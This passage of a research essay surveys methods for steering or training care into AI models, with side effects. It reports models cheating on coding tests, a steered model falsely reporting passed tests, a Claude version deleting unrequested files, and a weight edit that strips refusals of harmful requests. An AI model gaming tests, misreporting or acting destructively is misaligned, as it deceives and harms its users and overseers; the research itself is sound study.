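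Even this test would still use a story about money. A stronger test would let the delivery robot's model act through tools while a program records how much time it gives up. The robot would meet a man who is lost, a man who is resting and says he is fine, and a fallen branch that it could safely drive over. Stopping would take two minutes on some runs and fifteen on others. If steering changed only the wording, the robot would speak more kindly but stop no more often. If steering made the model play a generous character, the robot would stop more often for both men. If steering made the model give more weight to need, the robot would stop more often for the lost man and still drive past the resting man.

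This wouldn't reveal why the model stops, and a very consistent performance of care would pass. But a performance that followed need so closely, even in unfamiliar situations and when helping required a real sacrifice, would meet the definition of care used here. Performed and real care would differ in practice only where the performance failed.

### Tests with tools and prices

Nobody seems to have added a vector for care to a model that uses tools and then measured what the model gives up for others. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) already provides most of such a test. In it, nine unsteered models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or swerve, which usually used 2 extra units of fuel. The program counted the animals hit, so the results didn't depend on a judge who might be swayed by kind words.

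Two kinds of obstacle, rocks and hay bales, served as controls. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which shows that they understood the fuel penalties. Flattening a hay bale used no fuel and hurt nobody. The bales revealed a difference between two models that both avoided nearly all the animals. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and 70% of the bales. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over about 1% of each, and its messages showed that it was trying not to damage the bales.

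The low rates depended on a line in the instructions saying that the crew would also be scored on its morality. Without that line, six models that reason before answering ran over 84 to 100% of the animals, so the instructions without it would be a good setting for a care vector, with much room for improvement. Mistral Small, whose weights are public, ran over about 90% of the animals with or without the line. A successful vector would reduce the share of animals it runs over by much more than the share of bales.

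If the model is really weighing what it gives up to help, it should also help less often when it has to give up more. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. But the tractors never ran out of fuel, so the model gave up fairly little by swerving, even at 8 units.

The benchmark also names the animal and lists the options, which makes the need obvious. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested whether ten models would identify a problem unprompted. The models booked trips for users who never mentioned animal welfare, and none did better than random booking at avoiding attractions that exploit animals.

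A model can be more willing to comfort others than to give them practical help, or the reverse. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines how five unsteered models treated other AI agents in realistic computing tasks. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted another agent, but it was the most willing to give up its own places in a shared queue so that the other could work. A test that scored only wording would have ranked it near the bottom. Claude Opus 4.8 was more generous with comfort than with resources.

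Cassel and colleagues also varied how much another agent needed help and how much the model had to give up to help, though only for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus kept to its own task when the other agent expressed no distress or moderate distress, and nearly always dropped the task when the distress was high. In a different role, it stepped in less often to stop one agent abusing another when doing so meant leaving more conversations unchecked. The researchers caution that these results don't prove concern for the other agent, since the model may be following human norms or treating the work as a shared goal. Labels also affected how Opus treated other models. In one task, it gave resources to a GPT model labelled as Opus 51% of the time, and to another Opus model labelled as GPT 15% of the time.

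Researchers have also steered agents' emotional states. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the positivity, intensity and sense of control in a model's emotional state. They report that the effects accumulated over an agent's successive decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors change misconduct, a question that belongs with the side effects of steering.

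*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, including persistence, caution about risk and deference to the user. All five, even the one for deference, mainly made the agent act more on its own. The share of its tool calls that asked the user a question fell from 78% to between 5% and 16% in the three conditions that worked best. A care vector could have the same effect, in which case the robot might stop for the old man more often but also decide where he lives without asking him.

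## Training care into the weights

The steering in the last two sections works only while software adds the vector. The maker of the delivery robot would have to run modified software on every robot, and anyone who copied the model without that software would get the unsteered version. To make care part of the model, a developer has to change its weights. A developer can use a direction or a steering vector to do this in at least six ways, but researchers have tried nearly all of them on traits other than care.

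| Method | What it does | What it needs | Closest use to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Replaces W with W + a(ddᵀ)W | A direction d, no training | More refusals of harmful requests |
| Activation target | Trains activations towards h + αv | Ordinary instructions and two opposite prompts | Less immoral play in text games |
| Representation rerouting | Trains unwanted activations away from their old direction | Unwanted texts and harmless texts | Fewer harmful replies |
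| Preventative steering | Adds αu during fine-tuning, then removes it | An unwanted trait's vector u and the fine-tuning data | Less of an "evil" trait |
| Steered reinforcement learning | Rewards a reply by r₀ + cα | A vector and tasks with checkable answers | More resistance to misleading users |
| Distillation | Trains a copy on a steered model's output | A vector and thousands of outputs | A happier tone |

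### Editing the weights directly

Each layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices. If z is a list of numbers inside a layer and W is the layer's output matrix, the layer adds h = Wz to the stream. To amplify a direction d of length 1, a developer replaces W with

W′ = W + a(ddᵀ)W

Here a sets the strength, and ddᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a list lying along d. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain why this works. Both steering of this kind and the layer's output are linear, so they combine into one matrix:

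W′z = Wz + a·d(dᵀWz) = h + a(d · h)d

The product d · h is the probe reading from the first toy model. The edit adds d in proportion to that reading, so the new reading is (1 + a)(d · h), and the part of h at right angles to d doesn't change. Because the stream is a sum of such outputs, editing every matrix that writes to it scales the total reading by the same factor, apart from changes in how later layers respond.

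The next table uses d = (0.6, 0.8) and compares an edit with a = 0.5 to ordinary steering, which adds d once regardless of what the layer computed.

| Layer's output h | Reading before | After the edit | After adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the robot's model has a reading of zero along the care direction when the robot meets the old man, the edit changes nothing. The edit makes a negative reading more negative, which moves the model further from care.

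This could easily happen. Cadile's readings for Phi-3-mini's replies were all negative, even for the caring ones, so amplifying that direction would push every reply further toward the uncaring end.

Ordinary steering adds a constant offset, and no change to W can reproduce that, because any matrix turns a list of zeros into zeros. The developer has to add a bias term b = αd, so that the layer outputs Wz + b. Llama and many other current models have no bias terms at these points, so adding one requires a small change to the architecture. A bias also acts on every token, including the user's, whereas a researcher who steers at run time can limit the vector to the reply.

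Glass and colleagues used the amplifying edit to shorten the replies of five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from an average of 108 tokens to 61. But every test prompt ended by asking for a very brief summary, so the edit strengthened a tendency the prompt had already brought out. Similarly, a care edit might make a model respond more strongly to "please be kind" but do little when nobody asks. Setting a to 1 in every layer produced degenerate text, so the researchers had to tune the strength layer by layer.

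Reversing the sign gives W − a(ddᵀ)W, which shrinks the component along d and removes it at a = 1. Glass and colleagues used this to cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. They mainly wanted to know whether such edits survive further training, which is covered in the section on how long the trait lasts. A developer could remove a direction for contempt in the same way, but that won't necessarily make the model help anyone.

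Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used a different edit to make models refuse more often:

W′ = W + a·d w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. Multiplying w̄ by z gives the average of the entries in the layer's output, so the push along d depends on that average, not on the reading. With a = 0.5, the output (4, −3) has an average of 0.5, and its reading rises from 0 to 0.25, so the edit can create a component along d where there was none. The output (1, −2) has an average of −0.5, and its reading falls from −1 to −1.25. The average entry has no obvious connection to refusal, so the method seems to depend on that average usually having the same sign.

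The method still worked for refusal. Using a direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, it increased refusals of harmful requests in all nine safety-trained models, including from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B. Compliance with harmless requests fell most in the smallest model, from 98.6% to 91.4%. Neither team tried to amplify care. Anyone who does should first check that the readings for care are positive in the situations that matter, which requires only a probe.

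### Training activations towards a target

A developer can avoid the problem with zero by training the model to reach a chosen activation. The low-rank method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 17 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536. The amplifying edit is the simplest case of this low-rank update, with B = ad and A = dᵀW fixed in advance.

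Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take an ordinary instruction and its reply from a general dataset.
2. Run the original model on the text as it stands, then with a prompt that asks for the trait, then with a prompt that asks for its opposite.
3. Subtract the activations under the second prompt from those under the first. This gives a contrast vector v for this particular text.
4. Set the target t = h + αv, where h is the original activation on the plain text. The researcher can also add a multiple of a fixed direction.
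5. Run the model with its add-on matrices on the plain text, and adjust B and A to shrink the distance between its activation h′ and the target.

The loss is ‖h′ − t‖, the length of the difference between the model's activation h′ and the target t, and is computed only on the tokens of the reply. In the first toy model, t would be the steered activation, (4.2, 2.6). If the model currently produces h′ = (3.9, 2.2), the difference is (−0.3, −0.4) and the loss is 0.5.

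The target includes the whole vector even where the original reading is zero or negative, so this method can add a component the model lacked. It also needs no bias term, because training only has to come close to adding the vector on inputs that occur in practice, even though no matrix can add the same vector to every possible input.

The method also doesn't require training examples of caring replies. Zou and colleagues used Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and described the trait in the two prompts. For the robot, these might be "Put the people you meet first, even if the parcel is late" and "Put the parcel first, whatever happens around you". Training would then build the model's interpretation of those two prompts into the weights, including any tendency to neglect the task for reasons unrelated to people.

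Training the weights achieved about two thirds of the gain from run-time steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 31.0% without intervention. Adding a fresh contrast vector for each input at run time raised this to 47.9%, but took more than three times the computation. Training the model towards the same kind of target raised its score to 42.3% with almost no extra computation per reply. A 13-billion-parameter model kept a similar share of the gain.

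Zou and colleagues came closest to instilling care when they trained the two models to be less immoral and less inclined to seek power, then had them play 30 text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The smaller model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and the larger one's from 96.6 to 92.4. Training the smaller model in the opposite direction raised its score to 110.0. These scores are based on the models' choices in the games rather than the tone of their text, a kind of measurement that is rare in this field.

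But the reductions are small, and the smaller model's game reward barely changed while the larger one's rose slightly, so neither model gave anything up. Refraining from harm without giving anything up is much easier than stopping for the old man when that will make the parcel late.

*Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (2024) also used a loss on activations, but only to train language models to recognise empathy. The models learned to give similar internal representations to stories that describe similar experiences in different words, and dissimilar ones to other stories. A model trained this way may match one story of grief with another, but the loss does not train the model to help someone who is grieving. Self-other overlap training is a related method that brings a model's activations about itself and about others closer together.

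### Rerouting unwanted activations

A developer can also specify the activations to avoid instead of choosing a target. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) does this for harmful replies with representation rerouting. This method trains the same kind of low-rank matrices on one set of harmful text and one of harmless text, with a separate loss for each.

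For harmful text, the loss is the cosine between the original activation h and the new activation h′, with negative values counted as zero:

L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h′))

For harmless text, it is the distance between the two:

L₂ = ‖h − h′‖

L₁ trains the model to turn harmful activations away from their old direction, and L₂ trains it to keep harmless ones unchanged. The total loss is c₁L₁ + c₂L₂. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value, while c₂ rises from zero to that same value. Training therefore focuses first on redirecting harmful activations, then puts increasing weight on preserving harmless ones.

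A model trained to refuse would refuse most harmful requests before producing any harmful text, so the researchers removed the requests from the training data and kept only the harmful replies. They also added examples of proper refusals to the harmless set so that training wouldn't damage the model's refusals. On Llama-3-8B, a range of attacks meant to extract harmful replies succeeded 38.1% of the time before training and 3.8% after. The model's conversation score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

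Rerouting trains the model to move away from an activation without specifying a destination. Suppose a callous reply has the activation (3, 1). Moving it to (1, −3), (−1, 3) or (−3, −1) brings L₁ to zero. Even with only two numbers there are many acceptable destinations, and an activation with thousands of numbers has vastly more, hardly any of which would correspond to care.

Interrupting or garbling the model's answer is enough for a harmful request, such as one from someone who wants a bomb. But the old man on the kerb still gets no help if the robot's model starts to write "Not my problem" and then breaks off into nonsense.

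To instil care, the developer also has to supply a target, for instance by replacing L₁ with the distance to h + αv, where v is a care vector. This makes rerouting the 2023 method plus a second loss that protects harmless text. The 2024 paper mentions routing activations to meaningful directions, such as the one for refusal, but leaves this to future work. Nobody seems to have published a version that reroutes uncaring activations towards care.

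Such a version would depend heavily on its harmless set, which should include curt replies such as "Stay here, I have called an ambulance" and requests such as a novelist's for a cruel character's lines. If these ended up among the uncaring texts, training would push the model away from brisk help and towards soothing talk.

### Preventing fine-tuning from removing care

A model that already gives weight to others' needs may stop doing so after later training. For example, a company might fine-tune the robot's model on years of dispatch messages in which drivers ignore everyone they pass. Fine-tuning can teach a model to be uncaring. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic personas, then gave them a questionnaire about empathy. On one scale of emotional empathy, the manipulative models averaged 2.39, compared with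 4.64 for the unmodified ones. A model can also get better at reading people while losing concern for them. The narcissistic models scored 4.16 on understanding other people's feelings, compared with 3.62 for the unmodified ones.

Preventative steering is meant to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait, such as callousness, during fine-tuning. It adds the trait's vector u during training, so that each activation h becomes h + αu, and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual explanation that the added vector already supplies the trait that would help the model fit the data, so the weights don't have to move in that direction.

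For example, suppose the model's reading for callousness is 0, and the dispatch messages are easiest to predict at a reading of 3.

- With no vector, training raises the model's own reading from 0 to 3, where it stays.
- With a vector that adds 3, the total is already right, so training leaves the model's own reading at 0.
- With a vector that adds 5, the total is too high, and training lowers the model's own reading to −2. Once the developer removes the vector, the model is less callous than it was at the start.

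In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this push directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on replies that recommend things like isolating and manipulating people. At the start of training, they computed the direction in which each training step would move the activations, and measured the cosine between that direction and an "evil" persona vector. The cosine was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with the vector added at a strength of 2. The sign flipped, though both values are tiny, as is usual in spaces with thousands of dimensions. By the end of training, the model's own activations were lower along the evil vector than the original model's, as in the third case above.

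On a scale of 0 to 100, the fine-tuned model's evil score was 91.7 without protection and 33.3 with it. Random vectors and a sycophancy vector of the same length barely helped, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. Raising the strength to 9 lowered the score to 2.8, but strong settings also stopped the model from learning harmless things from the same data. When the researchers wrote all the evil replies in capitals, an unprotected model learned to use capitals 99% of the time, while one steered at a strength of 2 used them only 51% of the time. In the delivery robot's case, the robot might not learn some of the skills the company was fine-tuning it for.

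The push explanation is only partly right. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector, preventative steering still worked, though less well (the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2 in a shorter run). For hallucination, the tendency to make things up, the signal flipped as expected, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

A developer who wants a more caring model should therefore add the *uncaring* vector during fine-tuning. Adding a care vector would supply care from outside, and training on ordinary text would tend to make the model itself less caring to compensate.

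Preventative steering might also increase care even when the training data is harmless. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary medical answers and on text the model had written itself. Adding a sycophancy vector during training reduced sycophancy from its usual level to about zero. Researchers could try the same with a vector for ignoring people in need.

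Chen and Arditi also compared preventative steering with subtracting a vector at run time. They taught the model 1,000 new facts, which made it hallucinate more, and used each method to bring hallucination back to its original level. The model then recalled 79% of the new facts with preventative steering and 37% with the run-time vector, compared with 93% with neither. Preventative steering also preserved general knowledge better. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that it can still change refusals, which the next section covers.

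Inoculation prompting can have a similar effect without access to activations. The developer puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and removes it after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this one sentence almost completely prevented three narrow datasets from making a model broadly malicious. In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, prompting protected the original model about as well as the vector did, but it had much less effect on a model that was already evil. When they trained such a model further on evil data, preventative steering lowered its score by 61 points relative to training without protection, while a set of three prompts lowered it by less than one point.

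None of these experiments tested care as defined here. The judge was instructed to score "evil" by whether a reply seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering, and a model that drives past the old man without a word does none of those things. A vector for indifference might behave differently. Even between closely related traits, the protection isn't equal in both directions. At a strength of 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

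Grant and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests a more direct way to train in a trait. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary data without adding any vector, but forced the training signal at every layer to point towards evil. The evil score rose from 0 to 97.7 without any evil examples. A researcher could presumably do the same with a care direction and no caring text. But forcing the signal also severely damaged coherence, which fell from 89.4 to as low as 31.0, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the mechanism than as a training method.

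### Steering during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This works poorly for rare behaviour. If the robot's model drives past the old man in every attempt, no attempt contains the caring behaviour that training is meant to reinforce.

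Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, get around this by steering the attempts. For each prompt, the model writes replies at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for a reply is

r = r₀ + cα

where r₀ is the reward for doing the task correctly, α is the strength at which the model wrote the reply, and c sets how much the trait counts. Training then updates the model without the vector, so that it learns to produce by itself what it had produced with help.

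With c = 1 and five correct replies worth 1 each, the rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, and the most strongly steered reply has the largest advantage, 1.41. If steering at 0.3 makes that reply wrong, its reward drops to 0.3 and its advantage to −1.71, and the reply steered at 0.15 then has the largest advantage, 1.20. Training therefore moves the model towards the trait only as far as its replies stay correct.

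The method needs a steering vector and tasks with checkable answers. For each trait, a stronger model rewrote the trained model's own answers in two opposite styles, and the researchers computed the vector from 200 such pairs. In the main tests, Qwen3-4B answered general-knowledge and mathematics questions. Its general-knowledge answers scored 26.3 for expert style before training and 64.3 after, compared with 30.6 when the researchers rewarded expert style directly without steering. Accuracy was also higher, at 75.4% against 63.5%.

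Of the four traits, the closest to care was sticking to a correct answer when the user asserts a wrong one. Under that pressure, the original model was right 23.6% of the time, and the model trained with steering was right 64.2%. A caring model sometimes has to contradict people for their own good, but the tests didn't measure whether the model would help them.

The reward formula has a serious weakness for training care, because the bonus cα depends on how strongly the researcher steered and nobody checks whether the reply was caring. If the vector contains some flattery, training rewards flattery at the same rate. On the other hand, the method has no judge that warm words could mislead. The researchers name the vector's quality as the key limitation, and their proof that the method can learn faster than ordinary rewards assumes that steering favours the right behaviour.

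The formula also suits traits that are compatible with the task, such as writing style. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0. A run steered at 0.3 in which the robot stops for the old man earns 0.3c, while an unsteered run in which it drives past him earns 1. Stopping earns more only if c is above 3.3, and at that level the bonus would outweigh nearly any mistake, including taking him to the wrong house. It would be better to count helping as part of the task reward r₀. A simulation could do that by recording whether the man got home, and steering would then only have to ensure that some attempts include stopping.

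### Training a copy on a steered model's output

The simplest way to transfer a steered trait is to have the steered model write a lot of text and fine-tune an unsteered copy on it. A copy trained on ordinary replies would be expected to pick up their style. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the trait can transfer even when the text contains only numbers.

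Earlier work had shown that if a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, a copy trained on those sequences also comes to prefer owls. Blank and colleagues traced most of this effect to a single vector. They found that the instruction shifted the first model's activations in a direction similar to the one in which training shifted the copy's. Removing the vector while the first model wrote its numbers nearly eliminated the effect, and adding the vector without any instruction produced it.

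They then trained copies on numbers from models steered towards happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, nature and conciseness. When asked ordinary questions, the copies behaved as if they were being steered themselves. A plausible explanation is that adding a vector changes the probabilities of all the model's words, including numbers, in ways unrelated to the vector's meaning. The copy could then predict those numbers slightly better if its activations shifted the same way. Each training step would therefore push them slightly but consistently in the vector's direction, and the copy would acquire the vector's meaning along with its effect on numbers.

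Several conditions limit the method:

- The vector has to work at run time. Copies learned even random vectors, but their behaviour changed only when the vector itself could bring out the trait. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which steered weakly, left the copies' style much as it was.
- With numbers as the training text, the copy has to start from the same model, because the side effects of a vector on numbers differ between models.
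- The effect appeared with low-rank training and not when the researchers trained all the weights, although a weaker trace of the vector sometimes remained. It also required an optimiser, such as Adam, that adjusts the step size for each weight.

These results suggest that gains in care would be modest. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, steering barely raised Llama-3.1-8B's emotional reactions, so a copy trained on the steered model's output would probably gain little. The direction for explorations looks more promising because it steered the model better.

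Filtering the training data may not remove the effects of a steering vector's faults, so the faults have to be removed from the vector itself. For example, a developer might have a steered model write 10,000 caring replies and discard those that flatter the user. If the vector contains flattery, a copy of the model may still learn it from the remaining replies, or even from lists of numbers the steered model wrote.

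Nobody seems to have distilled a care vector in this way. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest, but it used prompts instead of steering. It prompted a large model to rewrite replies to be more empathetic, then trained smaller models on the results. One prompt defined compassion as being moved to help. The content of the text conveys the trait, so the smaller models can be of a different kind from the large one. This is a form of training on caring text, which a later section compares with steering.

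### What each kind of change can express

A trained vector can do some of what fine-tuning does. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that steering and fine-tuning overlap a great deal for small changes, but that each can do things the other can't. They use "steering" more broadly than the rest of the field does, to include both fixed vectors and small trained functions that change an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself.

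Changing a layer's output weights and steering its output have different effects because the layer adds its result to its input. If x is the incoming activation and F(x) is what the layer computes from it, the output is x + F(x). Changing the output weights rescales F(x) but leaves x alone. Steering after the addition changes the sum, so x and F(x) change together.

We can show this with a single number. Let the output be x + F(x), where F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. An input of 2 then gives 4, and an input of −2 gives −2. Suppose we want 4 and −1 instead.

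| Change | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 | Can it give 4 and −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output weights: x + wF(x) | 2 + 2w | −2 | No, the second output is stuck at −2 |
| Scaling the sum: b(x + F(x)) | 4b | −2b | No, both outputs scale together |
| Fixed vector: x + F(x) + k | 4 + k | −2 + k | No, both outputs move by the same amount |
| Both: b(x + wF(x)) | b(2 + 2w) | −2b | Yes, with b = 0.5 and w = 3 |

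Real models have many layers and dimensions, which give each method ways around these limits. On six tests of reasoning and comprehension, trained steering functions with at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. Even one trained vector per layer, the same for every input, came within 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. So fixed vectors can do much more when researchers train one for each layer than when they compute a single vector from averages and add it at one layer.

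Training both kinds of change at once didn't help much at first, because they tended to learn the same thing. Adila and colleagues then forced the two changes into directions at right angles to each other. The combination sometimes beat full fine-tuning, for example by one point on school arithmetic in a small Gemma model, but it did slightly worse in a small Llama model. All of these tests measured correct answers, so it is an open question whether the same pattern holds for a trait like care.

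The last two rows of the table suggest looking for a method that can change how the robot responds to one situation without changing how it responds to another. A fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount in every situation at the point where it is added, so it may make the robot more likely to stop both for the lost man and for the man who is only resting. A robot that gives weight to need would respond differently to the two. Later layers might turn the uniform shift into that distinction, but a developer who wants it reliably should use a more selective method and train on both kinds of situation.

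## Side effects: flattery, errors and changed refusals

Steering towards care also changes every other trait whose direction overlaps with the care vector, as it changed flattery in the first toy model. Nobody knows these overlaps in advance for a real model, so a developer has to check the model's behaviour for side effects.

### Lovingness and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues added their emotion vectors, computed from stories about each emotion, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it replied to users who held implausible beliefs or pushed back on its answers. They scored the replies for sycophancy and for harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity). Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector raised sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three lowered sycophancy but raised harshness.

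In one test, a user writes that they painted a flood six months before it happened and a person before meeting them. They are now scared to paint disasters and ask what Claude thinks. The steered replies below used a strength of 0.1, a tenth of an activation's usual length.

| Steering | Reply to the belief | Reply to the fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains it by coincidence and selective memory, and suggests sealing a dated painting in front of a witness | Calls the fear real and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety |
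| "Loving" added | Suggests "extraordinary intuition" and calls the paintings a "profound gift" | Recommends painting sunrises and healing instead |
| "Loving" subtracted | Gives much the same explanations more bluntly, and says proof should be "trivial" | Doesn't mention it |
| "Calm" subtracted | Swears, and tells the user they are having a mental breakdown | Orders them, in capitals, to see a psychiatrist immediately |

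The "loving" reply has the kindest tone but probably does the user the most harm, because it confirms the belief that frightens them. The unsteered reply corrects the belief and responds to the fear. For this user, adding lovingness made the model less caring in any sense beyond wording.

The "loving" vector is also active when Claude gives sycophantic replies without steering. When a user said their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights, the vector's activation was high while Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave them and fell while Claude explained how readily brains find patterns. But acknowledging someone's comfort isn't necessarily flattery, so high activation doesn't show that a reply is sycophantic.

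A highly active "loving" vector doesn't always come with flattery, either. Another user said they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listened, and asked it not to object. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the base model and the finished assistant. The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before gently raising a concern. The finished assistant said straight away that the isolation was a warning sign. Its "elated" vector was less active than the base model's and its "weary" and "gloomy" vectors were more active, while "loving" stayed high. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to push back honestly and warmly, as a trusted adviser would.

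An independent project from 2026 repeated the steering on two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding a mixture of "happy", "loving" and "proud" raised sycophancy in both, but subtracting it made only Qwen harsher. The effect on flattery therefore seems more general than the effect on harshness.

The same project tested whether a wish for approval explains the flattery. A vector for approval-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy in Qwen from about 20% without steering to about 80%. After the author removed the part this vector shared with positive emotion, it no longer raised sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. The author hopes the remaining vector could reduce flattery without making a model harsh, but in Qwen it lowered sycophancy only to about 18%, barely below the unsteered rate.

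A developer could try the same subtraction on a care vector. In the first toy model, care lay along v = (0.6, 0.8) and flattery along u = (1, 0). Removing the flattery component from v gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Steering with this vector at a strength of 2 leaves the flattery reading unchanged and raises the care reading by 1.28, compared with 2 when steering with v.

This works only if flattery has a single direction, and in some models it doesn't. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreeing with false factual claims to agreeing with users' opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for these two kinds of sycophancy point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector moved it by only 19. Removing one of these vectors from a care vector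 for Llama could therefore leave much of the other kind of sycophancy in place.

### Calm, cheating and haste

Emotion vectors also change what a model does when it works alone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so Claude could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

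As the steering strength rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate fell from about 65% to 10% with "calm" and rose from about 5% to 70% with "desperate". These ranges overstate the change from ordinary behaviour because they start from a model steered the opposite way. On the list task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. At half the maximum strength, adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" raised this to 100%, while adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" lowered it to 0%.

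Subtracting the "calm" vector left traces in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", but adding the "desperate" vector sometimes left none. In the published example, Claude reasons in an even, methodical tone and then cheats, so a reader could not detect the vector's effect from the wording.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the open model Qwen3.6-27B from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well. None of the stories involved cheating. On one impossible coding task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction at a strength of 0.25 cut this to 39%, a larger drop than subtracting desperation produced. The steered model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

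At a strength of 0.5, the model stopped cheating because it no longer recognized that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. If cheating were the only measure, this setting would have scored best. A care vector could go wrong in the same way if it made the robot so calm that it no longer treated the old man's distress as a problem.

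Steering a model toward calm isn't reliably safe either. Anthropic studied destructive actions by an earlier version of its model Claude Mythos Preview, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions lead the model to act at once, while negative ones lead it to stop and think.

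The two findings are compatible if cheating comes from pressure after repeated failure and destructive actions come from haste. A direction for care will often include some positive emotion, so steering an agent with it risks making the agent hasty. A robot steered this way might lift the old man to his feet before checking whether he is hurt.

Some reported effects of steering toward calm may be due to chance. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), adding a "calm" vector first seemed to improve a model's score on hacking challenges by 6.4 percentage points. Over ten repetitions, the gain shrank to 2.1 points, which was within the margin of error. Adding a "desperate" vector, which points partly in the opposite direction to "calm", raised the score by 2.0 points.

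### Fine-tuning for warmth

The largest study of warmth and accuracy used fine-tuning instead of steering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models open questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

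The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warm training added 7.43 percentage points on average, and more when users mentioned sadness or stated a false belief:

| The user's message | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
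| The question and a wrong answer that the user believes | 11 |

Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on school arithmetic and on a broad knowledge test, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points.

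The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. These models' error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth probably caused the errors, not fine-tuning itself.

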